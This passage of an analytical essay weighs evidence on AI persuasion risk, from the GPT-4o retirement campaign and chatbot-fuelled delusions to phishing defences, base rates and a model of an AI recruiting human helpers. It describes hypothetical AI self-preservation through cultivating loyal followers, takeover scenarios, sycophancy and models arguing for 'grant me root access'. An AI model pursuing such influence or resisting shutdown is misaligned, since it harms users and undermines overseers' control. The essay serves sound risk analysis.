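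Two weeks later, just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with several hundred paper cranes, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 量子位. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who tried to build their own substitutes. By October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, but the campaigners had gone from demanding GPT-4o back to asking OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others could run it, and finally to asking only that it not delete them. OpenAI had not responded. Software developers could still pay to use some versions, though *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) says that this will end in January 2027.

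The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. It probably succeeded in August largely because many paying customers had lost the model on the same day and could cancel their subscriptions. By February, most of them had stopped using the model. If the 0.1% of ChatGPT's users who still used it amounted to several hundred thousand people, only a small fraction of them signed the petition, and very few turned up in person.

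Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, so developers may be willing to grant the campaigners' last request. Keeping the weights would do little for an AI with aims of its own, because a stored model can't do anything unless somebody runs it again.

### Influence or ordinary loyalty?

People can campaign for a product without being manipulated by it, and they did so long before chatbots. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers got the old one back within three months.

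Much of the GPT-4o campaign fits this pattern. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% and of dependence on GPT-4o for work in 13%. Posts that described the change as forced on users were much more likely to talk about rights (52% against 15%), but no more likely to express grief. Only 31 posts described it that way, so the comparison is shaky. Still, it suggests that some people were angry at how OpenAI had treated them, which has little to do with influence by the model.

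*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts, so these figures describe the most committed campaigners. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, sorted the posts into Wu's categories.

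Unlike a drink, an AI model can comfort its users and talk to them about its own withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. The model doesn't have to plan this, because a developer that trains it to please people may accidentally lead them to defend it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

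Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to recruit users as advocates. Conversations in which it raised its own retirement and steered users towards the campaign against it would be evidence, but Lai and Wu studied only public posts. An experiment could also compare two equally warm chatbots, only one of which says that it wants to keep running.

The effect could matter even if the model didn't intend it. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. If he was right, loyal users had helped keep a flawed model running after OpenAI first tried to remove it.

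### Delusions and AI personas

Some people have developed false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered mathematics capable of breaking internet encryption. He asked it dozens of times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. At its urging, he tried to warn the authorities. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly wrong.

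His case is unusually well documented because reporters could read the whole conversation. Families and users have also sued OpenAI, alleging in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated people.

It is hard to say how common such delusions are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people, but the estimate doesn't show whether chatbots caused these symptoms. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of the 800 million users would do so each year even if chatbots had no effect. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers, an unrepresentative group, about people they knew. He roughly estimated that chatbot-related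 psychosis affected between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people a year, depending on how strictly he defined it.

Prior vulnerability probably explains many of the cases, because a person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about it, just as others have fixated on the radio or television. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with its user. Kirk and colleagues found that making their model warmer also made it more sycophantic, or likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. Such a chatbot could make an existing delusion worse, and Brooks's case suggests that it can sometimes help to start one.

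A few users have started spreading an AI's messages. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described people who believed they had awakened a hidden personality in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted its manifestos online, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. Lopez thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. She worked from public posts, which can't show how many people tried such a prompt and lost interest. The spread isn't evidence that the AI planned it, because the messages people copy most will reach more people with or without a plan, as happens with chain letters.

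### The Memetic Cocoon

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, imagines an AI that deliberately cultivates such followers. This AI is very good at influencing people but can run only in a few large data centres, so people could still shut it down. If it tried to seize weapons or build a drone factory, somebody would probably notice and stop it. Winning over its developer's staff wouldn't be enough, because governments or the public could still intervene. It therefore starts by building a movement, in small steps that each attract little attention, and pursues its real aims only once shutting it down would be politically painful.

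The movement would have a different message for each audience. The most devoted followers would treat the AI as something close to a god. Others would see the religious language as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between people and AI. The most cynical would conclude that the AI was going to win anyway and that they had better join it. Because no single message would need to work on everybody, the scenario is more plausible than one in which an AI hypnotises the whole population. The author calls it very uncertain and presents it as a danger to consider, without claiming it is the most likely one.

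The AI would have to pursue a hidden aim for years. The author rates current AI at 3 out of 10 for this kind of planning, and even that may be too high. No agent is known to have kept an aim of its own after its assigned task ended. The AI would also need a way to carry its plan from one conversation to the next, and if it used written notes, the developer could find them.

Coordination between copies is less of an obstacle. OpenAI's agents used a neglected wiki to help one another in 2026, though people discovered it. Copies might not need to exchange messages, because copies with the same training tend to behave alike. GPT-4o won affection in millions of separate conversations without coordination. But the developer can change every copy at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update. Followers would also compare their conversations online and see where the messages contradicted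 each other. And an AI's supporters might not support its successor, since many people who loved GPT-4o disliked GPT-5.

Competition is a bigger problem for the scenario. The essay accepts that the scenario depends heavily on one AI, or something close to it, dominating the rest, and gives present conditions only 2 out of 10 on this. If several AIs were capable of taking over, one with a faster method would probably try first. Rival chatbots can also contradict each other, as Gemini did for Brooks. But competition doesn't protect people from attachment. Companies competing for users have a reason to make their chatbots warmer, so many AIs could each gain devoted users even if none led a movement.

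The essay also argues that building support is safer for the AI than seizing power, because people notice open threats faster than changes in belief. The case of GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt this. Its users' attachment was highly visible, and OpenAI responded by moving their emotional conversations to other models and presenting lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. The essay also relies on historical examples of ideologies that succeeded, but most movements never grow large, and even the Unification Church failed to recruit most of the people who came to its workshops.

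The essay's highest score, 8 out of 10, is for how unthinkable it would already be to shut down AI in its current form. That has little to do with affection, since a company that runs its payroll on an AI would fight to keep it even if nobody there felt attached to it.

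## What protects people and organisations, and does it work?

To guard against forged emails, a company could train its accounts clerk to recognise them, put warnings on suspicious messages, or stop her from releasing money alone. The developer of an AI system could also train it not to deceive her. Several large workplace studies have tested staff training, with mostly disappointing results.

### Training people to spot deception

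Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of lesson with a control group that saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Which email people received affected the click rate far more than training did. How recently they had taken the annual security course made no detectable difference.

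The lessons may have done little because few people read them. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory courses on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Neither a lecture nor a lecture with exercises significantly changed how many people clicked on a fake email or reported it. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

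Training can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees, half the participants saw a page with an optional lesson whenever they fell for a fake email. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, and the other half clicked 3,087 times. Among people who later remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found a similar pattern in the records of 19,341 university staff. They estimate that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails largely avoided this.

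*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result, from 20 subsidiaries of a European company. Employees who fell for a fake email had to finish a lesson before going back to work, and the success rate of the fake attacks halved within six months. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails ranged from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of recipients. Emails that were easier to spot could explain part of the fall.

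Employees can still protect each other by reporting suspicious messages. In 36–55% of the cases that Rozema and Davis examined, somebody reported the email before anyone else clicked on it, which would give security staff a chance to delete the remaining copies. This works best against mass mailings, because if an AI writes to only one clerk, no colleague will have seen the message first.

### Warnings and labels

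Warnings on individual emails worked much better than training. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees whose fake emails carried a short warning clicked about a third as often as those who saw no warning, and a longer warning was not significantly better. But an email system can warn only about messages it identifies as suspicious.

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure people are told when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers. Knowing that they are dealing with an AI doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policy. People who were told that the writer was an AI changed their minds about as much as people who were told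 that the writer was a human expert. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written as less persuasive. The two findings are compatible, because someone can give an argument a low rating and still be influenced by it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels identifying a chatbot as AI in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A campaign chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

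A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't need the persuader's cooperation, unlike a law requiring campaigns to publish their chatbots' instructions. A fraudster would ignore such a law, and an AI with a hidden aim of its own would have no such instructions to publish. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people just before a conversation that AI can be prompted to manipulate and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Adding which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The reduction was only about 2 to 3.5 points out of 100, because the AI hadn't changed attitudes much even without a warning. People might also stop noticing a warning they saw every day.

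Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. But they remained about as sure that they were right, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. Warnings may also do little to protect people who have become attached to a chatbot, since the comfort it gives them may matter more than its arguments.

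### Checks that survive one person's mistake

Most of the staff Ho and colleagues studied eventually clicked on a fake email, so any large organisation should expect somebody to be fooled. It can arrange its work so that one mistake isn't enough to cause serious harm.

One common check is to confirm a request through a second channel. When an email asks a clerk to change a supplier's bank details, she calls the supplier on a number already in the company's files. This can work even if she believes the email, because whoever wrote it doesn't control who answers the phone. A call to the real manufacturer would probably have exposed Rimasauskas before Google or Facebook paid him.

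Checking a request through a second channel works only if that channel is independent of the first. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of an email about a secret transaction. A video call with several apparent colleagues removed those doubts, and the employee sent about $25 million. The colleagues were deepfakes, and the fraudsters had set up the call.

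Another check is to require two people to approve a payment. If a forged request fools any one person 10% of the time, it fools two people who examine it independently 1% of the time. But if the second person signs nine out of ten requests that the first has approved, the forgery succeeds 9% of the time, almost as often as with a single approver.

In 2015, the toymaker Mattel required two senior managers to approve payments. A finance executive received a request for $3 million from someone posing as the new chief executive. She counted herself as one approver and the supposed chief executive as the other, so she sent the money. Mattel recovered it because the next day was a bank holiday in China, which gave the police time to freeze the account. A compulsory delay on large payments to new accounts would give every company similar time.

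Software projects can also require a second person to review code, but many depend on one volunteer. Several accounts pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a small program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, to share his work. He gave control to a contributor called Jia Tan, who had been helpful for about two years. In 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it only because he was investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. He was an outsider who happened to look, like the student who warned the maintainer about Mythos 5's code.

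Spending limits protect a company even when everyone involved is deceived. If a clerk can release no more than £5,000 a day, a perfect forgery costs the company at most £5,000 that day, and the company has until the next day to notice before it can lose more. The same limit can apply to an AI agent that makes payments for the company.

All these checks take time, so a fraudster has good reason to insist that a payment is urgent. The checks also fail if senior staff can skip them, because a criminal posing as the chief executive can then skip them too. A rule without exceptions makes it easier for a junior employee to ring back, since she can follow it without accusing her boss. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases like these, which can't show how often the checks succeed.

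Identity checks at login have better measured results. Google reported in 2019 that sending users a code by text message had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, and that physical security keys had stopped all of both kinds. A key works only with the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake site can't use it to log in there. But a key can't prevent an employee from logging in to the real site and making a payment because she believes a lie.

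### Training the model

Developers can reduce manipulative messages by training their models to refuse to write them. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models comply instead, using the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test created at the research organisation FAR.AI. The test instructs a model to convince a simulated user of one of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement of serious crimes. Another AI then judges whether the model tried. In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in about 30% of the most harmful cases.

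*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested newer models and found that the results had diverged sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for its predecessor, although the rate fell to about 25% when it reasoned at greater length. Developers can evidently train a model to almost never do this, but the behaviour can return in the next model. All three models are now several generations old.

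The test also includes statements about undermining human control, such as "You should grant me root access to the system" (full control of a computer). This is close to what an AI seeking access would say. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for such statements or for conspiracy theories.

A model that refuses to manipulate people when told to may still do it when nobody has asked. Google DeepMind tested both situations. When the company told a model to manipulate people about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or fear. When the model had only a covert goal, 8.8% did. But using these tactics more often didn't reliably make the model more influential, so a developer could train them away and leave much of its influence intact. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says that Google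 now uses such evaluations to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Kowal and colleagues report that Google found this model attempted manipulation more often than earlier ones, but saw no evidence that it succeeded more often. They add that the test had too few data points to rule out a higher success rate.

Making a model more honest may help where labels fail. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who talked to a less flattering chatbot were more willing to repair their relationships. Claude Opus 5.5's clean record in the simulated hacking exercises is also encouraging, though the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

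A developer's training protects people only from that developer's models. In early 2026, Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They agreed to promote conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time. A fraudster can choose a model that doesn't refuse, so training is more useful for stopping a company's own agent from manipulating people as a shortcut than for preventing deliberate misuse.

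### AI that screens messages

Software removes most malicious email before anyone sees it, but so much arrives that some can still get through. HealthTech Magazine's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the healthcare organisation in the trial by Ho and colleagues receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even a filter that was 99.9% effective could let through about 15,000 malicious emails a month to roughly 23,000 employees. A stricter filter could also block legitimate emails, and wrongly blocking one in a thousand of those now delivered would hold up another 15,000 a month.

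AI can also monitor a conversation as it happens. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which a separate AI reads what a chatbot writes and warns the user about flattery, hidden brand promotion and similar tactics. In a test with 150 people, simple warnings during the conversation reduced the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Three other versions, which taught people about the tactics beforehand or made them respond to each prompt, had no significant effect. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the result needs repeating. Across all the groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so a warning may change what people do without making them better at spotting manipulation.

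It is unclear whether defensive AI is keeping pace with attackers, because each of these tests measures one tool at one moment. A criminal can start using a better model as soon as it is available, while a company has to buy a new filter, test it and connect it to its email. But defenders' software can also compare the bank details in a payment request with the supplier's real ones, and that check gets no harder when attackers' models write more persuasive emails.

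A screening AI can also be deceived, as Cass was when it gave its passwords to "George". Letting a screening AI block or delay a payment is therefore safer than letting it approve one. If a company uses the same model for its agents and its screening, both may make the same mistakes, so a model from another developer could be a better check.

Small businesses, volunteer software projects and private individuals are the least likely to have these protections. A person living alone has no second approver, and an employer's filter can't detect a romance scam on a private messaging service. Banks can provide some protection. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Protection may also be weaker in some languages. Begmuratov found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek, and screening tools built on such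 models could have the same weakness.

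## Can the human record be used as a base rate for AI?

A base rate needs a count of failures as well as successes. Kokotajlo found three conquests by small expeditions, but nobody knows how many similar expeditions failed.

### How many people tried?

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple way to estimate a chance of success from a short record:

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

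The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before we see any results, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three successes in three attempts, it gives the fourth an 80% chance of success.

| Attempts, of which three succeeded | Estimated chance for the next attempt |
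|---|---|
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

A sensible guess might be ten attempts if we count only well-armed European expeditions against rich states in the early 1500s, or closer to a thousand if we count every armed band that ever set out to seize a kingdom. Pedro de Alvarado's disastrous expedition is a failure under either definition.

The three conquests also fit the rule's assumptions badly. Pizarro spoke to Cortés before setting out, so the second success depended partly on the first. Kokotajlo also started with conquests he knew had succeeded, then looked for another.

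When the record is very short, Laplace's rule of succession gives unreliable estimates, because they depend mostly on its starting assumption. It gives something nobody has ever tried a 50% chance of success. If we treat Mythos 5's campaign against the software maintainer in July 2026 as one failed attempt, the rule gives the next such campaign a one in three chance of success.

### Which past cases count?

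Even with a complete count, a forecaster would have to choose which cases to include. An actuary could class a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons with other 60-year-olds, other smokers or other runners, and each class would give a different chance of dying within the year. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when probability is defined as how often something happens in a class of cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that other accounts of probability face versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

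For an AI that seeks power through people, the base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Coups have one of the highest success rates. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and in about half of them the plotters took power and held it for at least a week. At the other extreme is everyone who has ever wanted to rule a country. Nobody has counted these people, so the last row of the table uses invented numbers of 10 million such people in a century and 500 successes.

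| Reference class | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | Holding power for a week | About 50% |
| Fake phishing emails in the hospital trial | A click on the link | 10% for the median email |
| Guests at the Unification Church's London workshops | Still a member two years later | Under 4% |
| People who wanted to rule a country (invented numbers) | Ruling it | 0.005% |

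The rates differ partly because the counting starts at different points. Powell and Thyne counted only open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite. Such people already have power, and they usually act only when they think they can win. The count leaves out plots that the plotters abandoned or the police broke up. An AI with no allies would start at a much earlier stage, so a rate of 50% would overstate its chances.

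The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised estimating a probability from the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class here is AI agents that have tried to gain power by manipulating people, but it has almost no members. Any class large enough to give a stable rate consists of human beings.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined reference classes. His estimates for AI control over the resources people now hold were higher, at 5% to 60%. He concludes that the past gives a non-speculative reason for concern, but that most reference classes don't make extinction more likely than not. His estimates cover every route to disaster,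 so figures for manipulation alone would be even less certain.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that an AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class, and that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement. Some forecasters reply that people can learn what a forecaster expects from a number, but not from a word like "possible". That is a good reason to state a personal estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate a base rate.

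### How does an AI differ from the people in the record?

A forecaster might start from a human success rate and adjust it for how an AI differs. Several of these differences would raise the rate. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, in most major languages and in the jargon of almost any trade. It replies in seconds, and a failed attempt may cost a few cents, whereas a human fraudster would have spent an afternoon on it.

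The cost of skilled labour has limited whom people try to persuade. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) models persuasion by information as a mathematical problem and proves that finding a persuasive message is "NP-hard", which roughly means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Recognising a good message when given one is much easier. This helps to explain why a lawyer can change the mind of someone who already had access to all the facts, and why that work has needed so many hours of skilled labour. If AI makes this labour cheap, an AI system could target people whom no human con artist would have thought worth the trouble. But the problem is hard for an AI as well, so doubling its computing power may improve its arguments only slightly.

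Patience is another possible advantage. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and argues that an AI could wait too. It could wait only if it kept running with the same aims. Lenin had led his party for more than a decade by 1917, whereas GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. An AI with a long plan would have to ensure that its successor, chosen by its developer, shared its aims.

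Other differences would lower the rate. A cult can offer a convert a circle of friends and even a spouse, but a newly deployed AI has little to bargain with. An AI also can't hold office, so it couldn't gain power by appointment, as Hitler did when Hindenburg made him chancellor. A human ally would have to take the post, and could then ignore the AI.

An AI has also learned about family life, office work and the fear of losing a job from a great many written descriptions rather than from experience. Those descriptions may be enough for it to write a convincing email, but they may help less when it is posing as an employee and a suspicious colleague asks what it remembers of last year's Christmas party.

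Finally, the people an AI approaches may have AI systems of their own. A clerk today can paste a strange request into a chatbot and ask whether it looks like fraud. Most of the human record comes from a time when nobody could do that. Moctezuma, for example, couldn't ask anyone what the Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. The chatbot's advice might be wrong, though, and an attacker can use the same chatbot to rehearse.

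We don't have the data to say how large any of these adjustments should be. If we tripled a human success rate because an AI is fast, then halved it because the AI has no body, the result would be a precise number based on two guesses.

### What happens if an AI can keep trying?

A simple model can at least show which differences matter most. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for an AI seeking power.

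Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, looking for a helper. Each approach has a chance p of success and a chance r of exposing the AI and ending its whole campaign. If neither happens, the AI tries the next person with the same chances as before. Let P be the overall chance that it finds a helper before exposure stops it. Either the first approach works, or the AI ends up back where it started with probability 1 − p − r:

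P = p + (1 − p − r)P

Solving for P gives p/(p + r). If p is 1% and r is 4%, the AI has a 20% chance of finding a helper. If it needs three helpers and must find each under the same conditions, its chance of finding all three is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%.

The number of approaches doesn't appear in the formula because the AI keeps going until it succeeds or somebody stops it. With these inputs, one or the other happens after 20 approaches on average. A person who gave up after five would have only a 4.5% chance of succeeding, so persistence helps the AI, but it can't raise the chance above 20%, even if each approach takes no effort.

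The risk of exposure makes an enormous difference when the plan needs several people. In this table, p stays at 1%:

| Chance that an approach ends the campaign | Chance of finding one helper | Chance of finding three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.08% |

Only the ratio of p to r matters, so becoming ten times as persuasive would help the AI exactly as much as becoming ten times harder to expose. For the AI in the 4% row, either change would raise the chance of finding three helpers from 0.8% to 36%.

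The chance of success is much higher if exposure ends only the attempt in which it happens. An AI that makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500) and an 88% chance of succeeding at least three times. It is no more persuasive than the AI with a 0.8% chance, and does better only because nobody connects one failure with the next.

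Most ordinary fraud is close to this second case. An AI that runs only on its developer's computers is closer to the first, if the developer hears about the exposure and acts on it, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it stopped the July 2026 runs. If that agent had been running on open weights copied to computers around the world, no single organisation could have stopped it.

Sharing warnings can help even when nobody can switch the AI off. Suppose again that each approach has a 4% chance of exposure, but that each exposure halves the AI's chance of success with everyone it approaches afterwards. This could happen because banks block its accounts and companies recognise its story. The AI then has about a 37% chance of ever finding a helper, however many people it approaches, whereas without the warnings it would eventually find one.

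The figure of 99.3% also depends on the attempts being independent. A 1% success rate could mean that each person has a 1% chance of falling for a trick, or that the trick has a 1% chance of working on everybody and a 99% chance of working on nobody, for instance because every company phones suppliers before changing their bank details. In the second case, 500 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Phishing seems closer to the first case, since employees who avoided one fake email were only slightly less likely to click on the next. An AI could also learn from its failures and change the trick, which would make later attempts more likely to work.

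A success rate from the human record reflects the risk that human manipulators will be exposed. Applying it to an AI assumes that victims, banks and police would notice the AI as often as they notice people, and would do as much about it. If that assumption is wrong, it could throw off the estimate far more than any difference in eloquence between AIs and people.

### Is there a limit to persuasion?

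A persuasive enough AI might need so few attempts that the risk of being exposed would hardly matter. Whether an AI could become that persuasive depends partly on how close the best human persuaders already are to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could be much better at creating cults than the most successful cult leaders in history. On this view, an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people who would normally avoid cults. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes this argument and a reply from Scott Alexander in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024).

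Alexander put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that an ability stops at the highest level seen so far. An ancient Athenian might have guessed that nothing could get much colder than an Athenian winter. Physicists later found a real limit, absolute zero, but they had experiments and a theory to support it. Alexander knew of no comparable evidence for a limit on manipulation. He also thought Hubbard was the wrong benchmark, because people much more successful than Hubbard are no longer called cult leaders. He gave Hitler as the next level up. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), he had treated Hitler as a lower bound on the harm superintelligent persuaders could do.

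The point about burden of proof is sound, but Hitler's rise is a poor measure of persuasive skill. His speeches changed few votes, and he became chancellor through a deal with conservative politicians. Alexander answers that there has always been plenty of racism and discontent but only one Hitler. That could be a sign of rare talent, but we would see the same thing if thousands of agitators had tried and circumstances had favoured one of them. To judge between these explanations, we would need to know how many agitators failed, and we lack that count, as we do for the conquistadors.

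Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think that people are already near the limit of persuasive ability. He imagines an AI that starts by imitating the best human persuaders, then adds wide knowledge, unlimited time to think and close attention to every signal the other person gives. It could also try out many versions of a conversation on simulated people before choosing what to say, much as a chess program looks ahead. No human persuader has all these advantages, so this is a good argument that some improvement is possible. How much they would add depends on whether the simulated people respond as real ones would.

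Sceptics reply that some skills have low ceilings. A careful child can play noughts and crosses as well as any computer, while the best chess programs are far better than the best human players. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses, because people's reactions are hard to predict and people resist when they sense an opponent. Evolution may also have brought people closer to the ceiling in persuasion than in mathematics, since our ancestors depended on winning allies and did not need algebra. But evolution also favoured resistance to persuasion, and it shaped people who could be in only one place and hold one conversation at a time, whereas an AI system can hold many conversations at once.

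The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a related objection in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words), a sceptical talk on the dangers of AI. He argued that Stephen Hawking, however brilliant, couldn't have talked a cat into its carrier. The comparison is unfair to the AI, because cats don't understand English, while people often do what a written message asks. But it is a useful reminder that there may be no words that would make someone do what you want, even if you are much cleverer than they are.

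Experiments have settled a small part of this dispute. In short typed conversations about policy, AI was more persuasive than the best human debaters, and people kept up with it only when researchers artificially constrained it (Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*). We have no such comparison for founding a movement or keeping an accomplice loyal for years. There is no evidence that an AI could make anyone do anything just by finding the right words, and even hypnotists seem to depend on willing subjects.

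How quickly AI improves at persuasion will depend on whether developers can train it on real results. One argument in the discussion of the online essay *My brush with superhuman persuasion* is that a company could create a "super-persuader" by training a model on a large population of real users, for example to sell products on commission. Others doubt that anyone can measure persuasion well enough at that scale. Both may be right about different kinds of persuasion. A company can count sales within minutes, but it would take years to find out whether a model had won someone's lasting loyalty. We should therefore expect AI to surpass people first at quick requests with a measurable result, such as a request to approve a payment.

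### Would a small advantage be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* tries to avoid the dispute about limits. It replies to a friend of the author who thought there was something like an efficient market for power. The friend argued that society isn't like a computer that a hacker can suddenly take over, because people notice when something strange is happening and push back. The author replied that some individuals have taken over countries despite this, so a superintelligent AI could too. The AI would back a range of human allies, drop those who got nowhere and give more help to those who made progress.

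*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also considers the objection that dictators were mostly lucky. It responds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they took power, and that such explicit ambition is far more common among dictators than in the general population. This suggests that ambition helps, but we can infer little from it about an ambitious person's chances. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 has this kind of ambition and that every dictator does. A country with 100 million adults would have 10,000 such people and at most one dictator, so their average chance would be at most 0.01%. If an AI backed 100 of them at random, the chance that they included the eventual dictator would be at most 1%.

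The AI would therefore have to choose its allies well or greatly improve their chances. It might manage both, since it could watch many careers at once and write all their speeches. But any ally could expose it, and the ones worth backing are ambitious people who may not want a hidden partner. Rival politicians would have AI advisers too. One reader of the essay suggested that if AI made everybody more persuasive, more people would compete for power, which might end up more evenly spread.

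In the essay's alternative scenario, the AI starts by persuading the head of an AI company, who could give it access to hundreds of millions of users and to software that runs almost everywhere. The author thinks such people would be unusually easy to win over, because they already expect AI to turn out well and feel attached to what they have built. This version of the argument is more worrying because the AI would need far fewer helpers than it would to take over a country. However, the company's engineers, board and investors could object. Human history also contains no close parallel, because no con artist has ever been the product that the victim's company sells.

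### What can a forecaster take from history?

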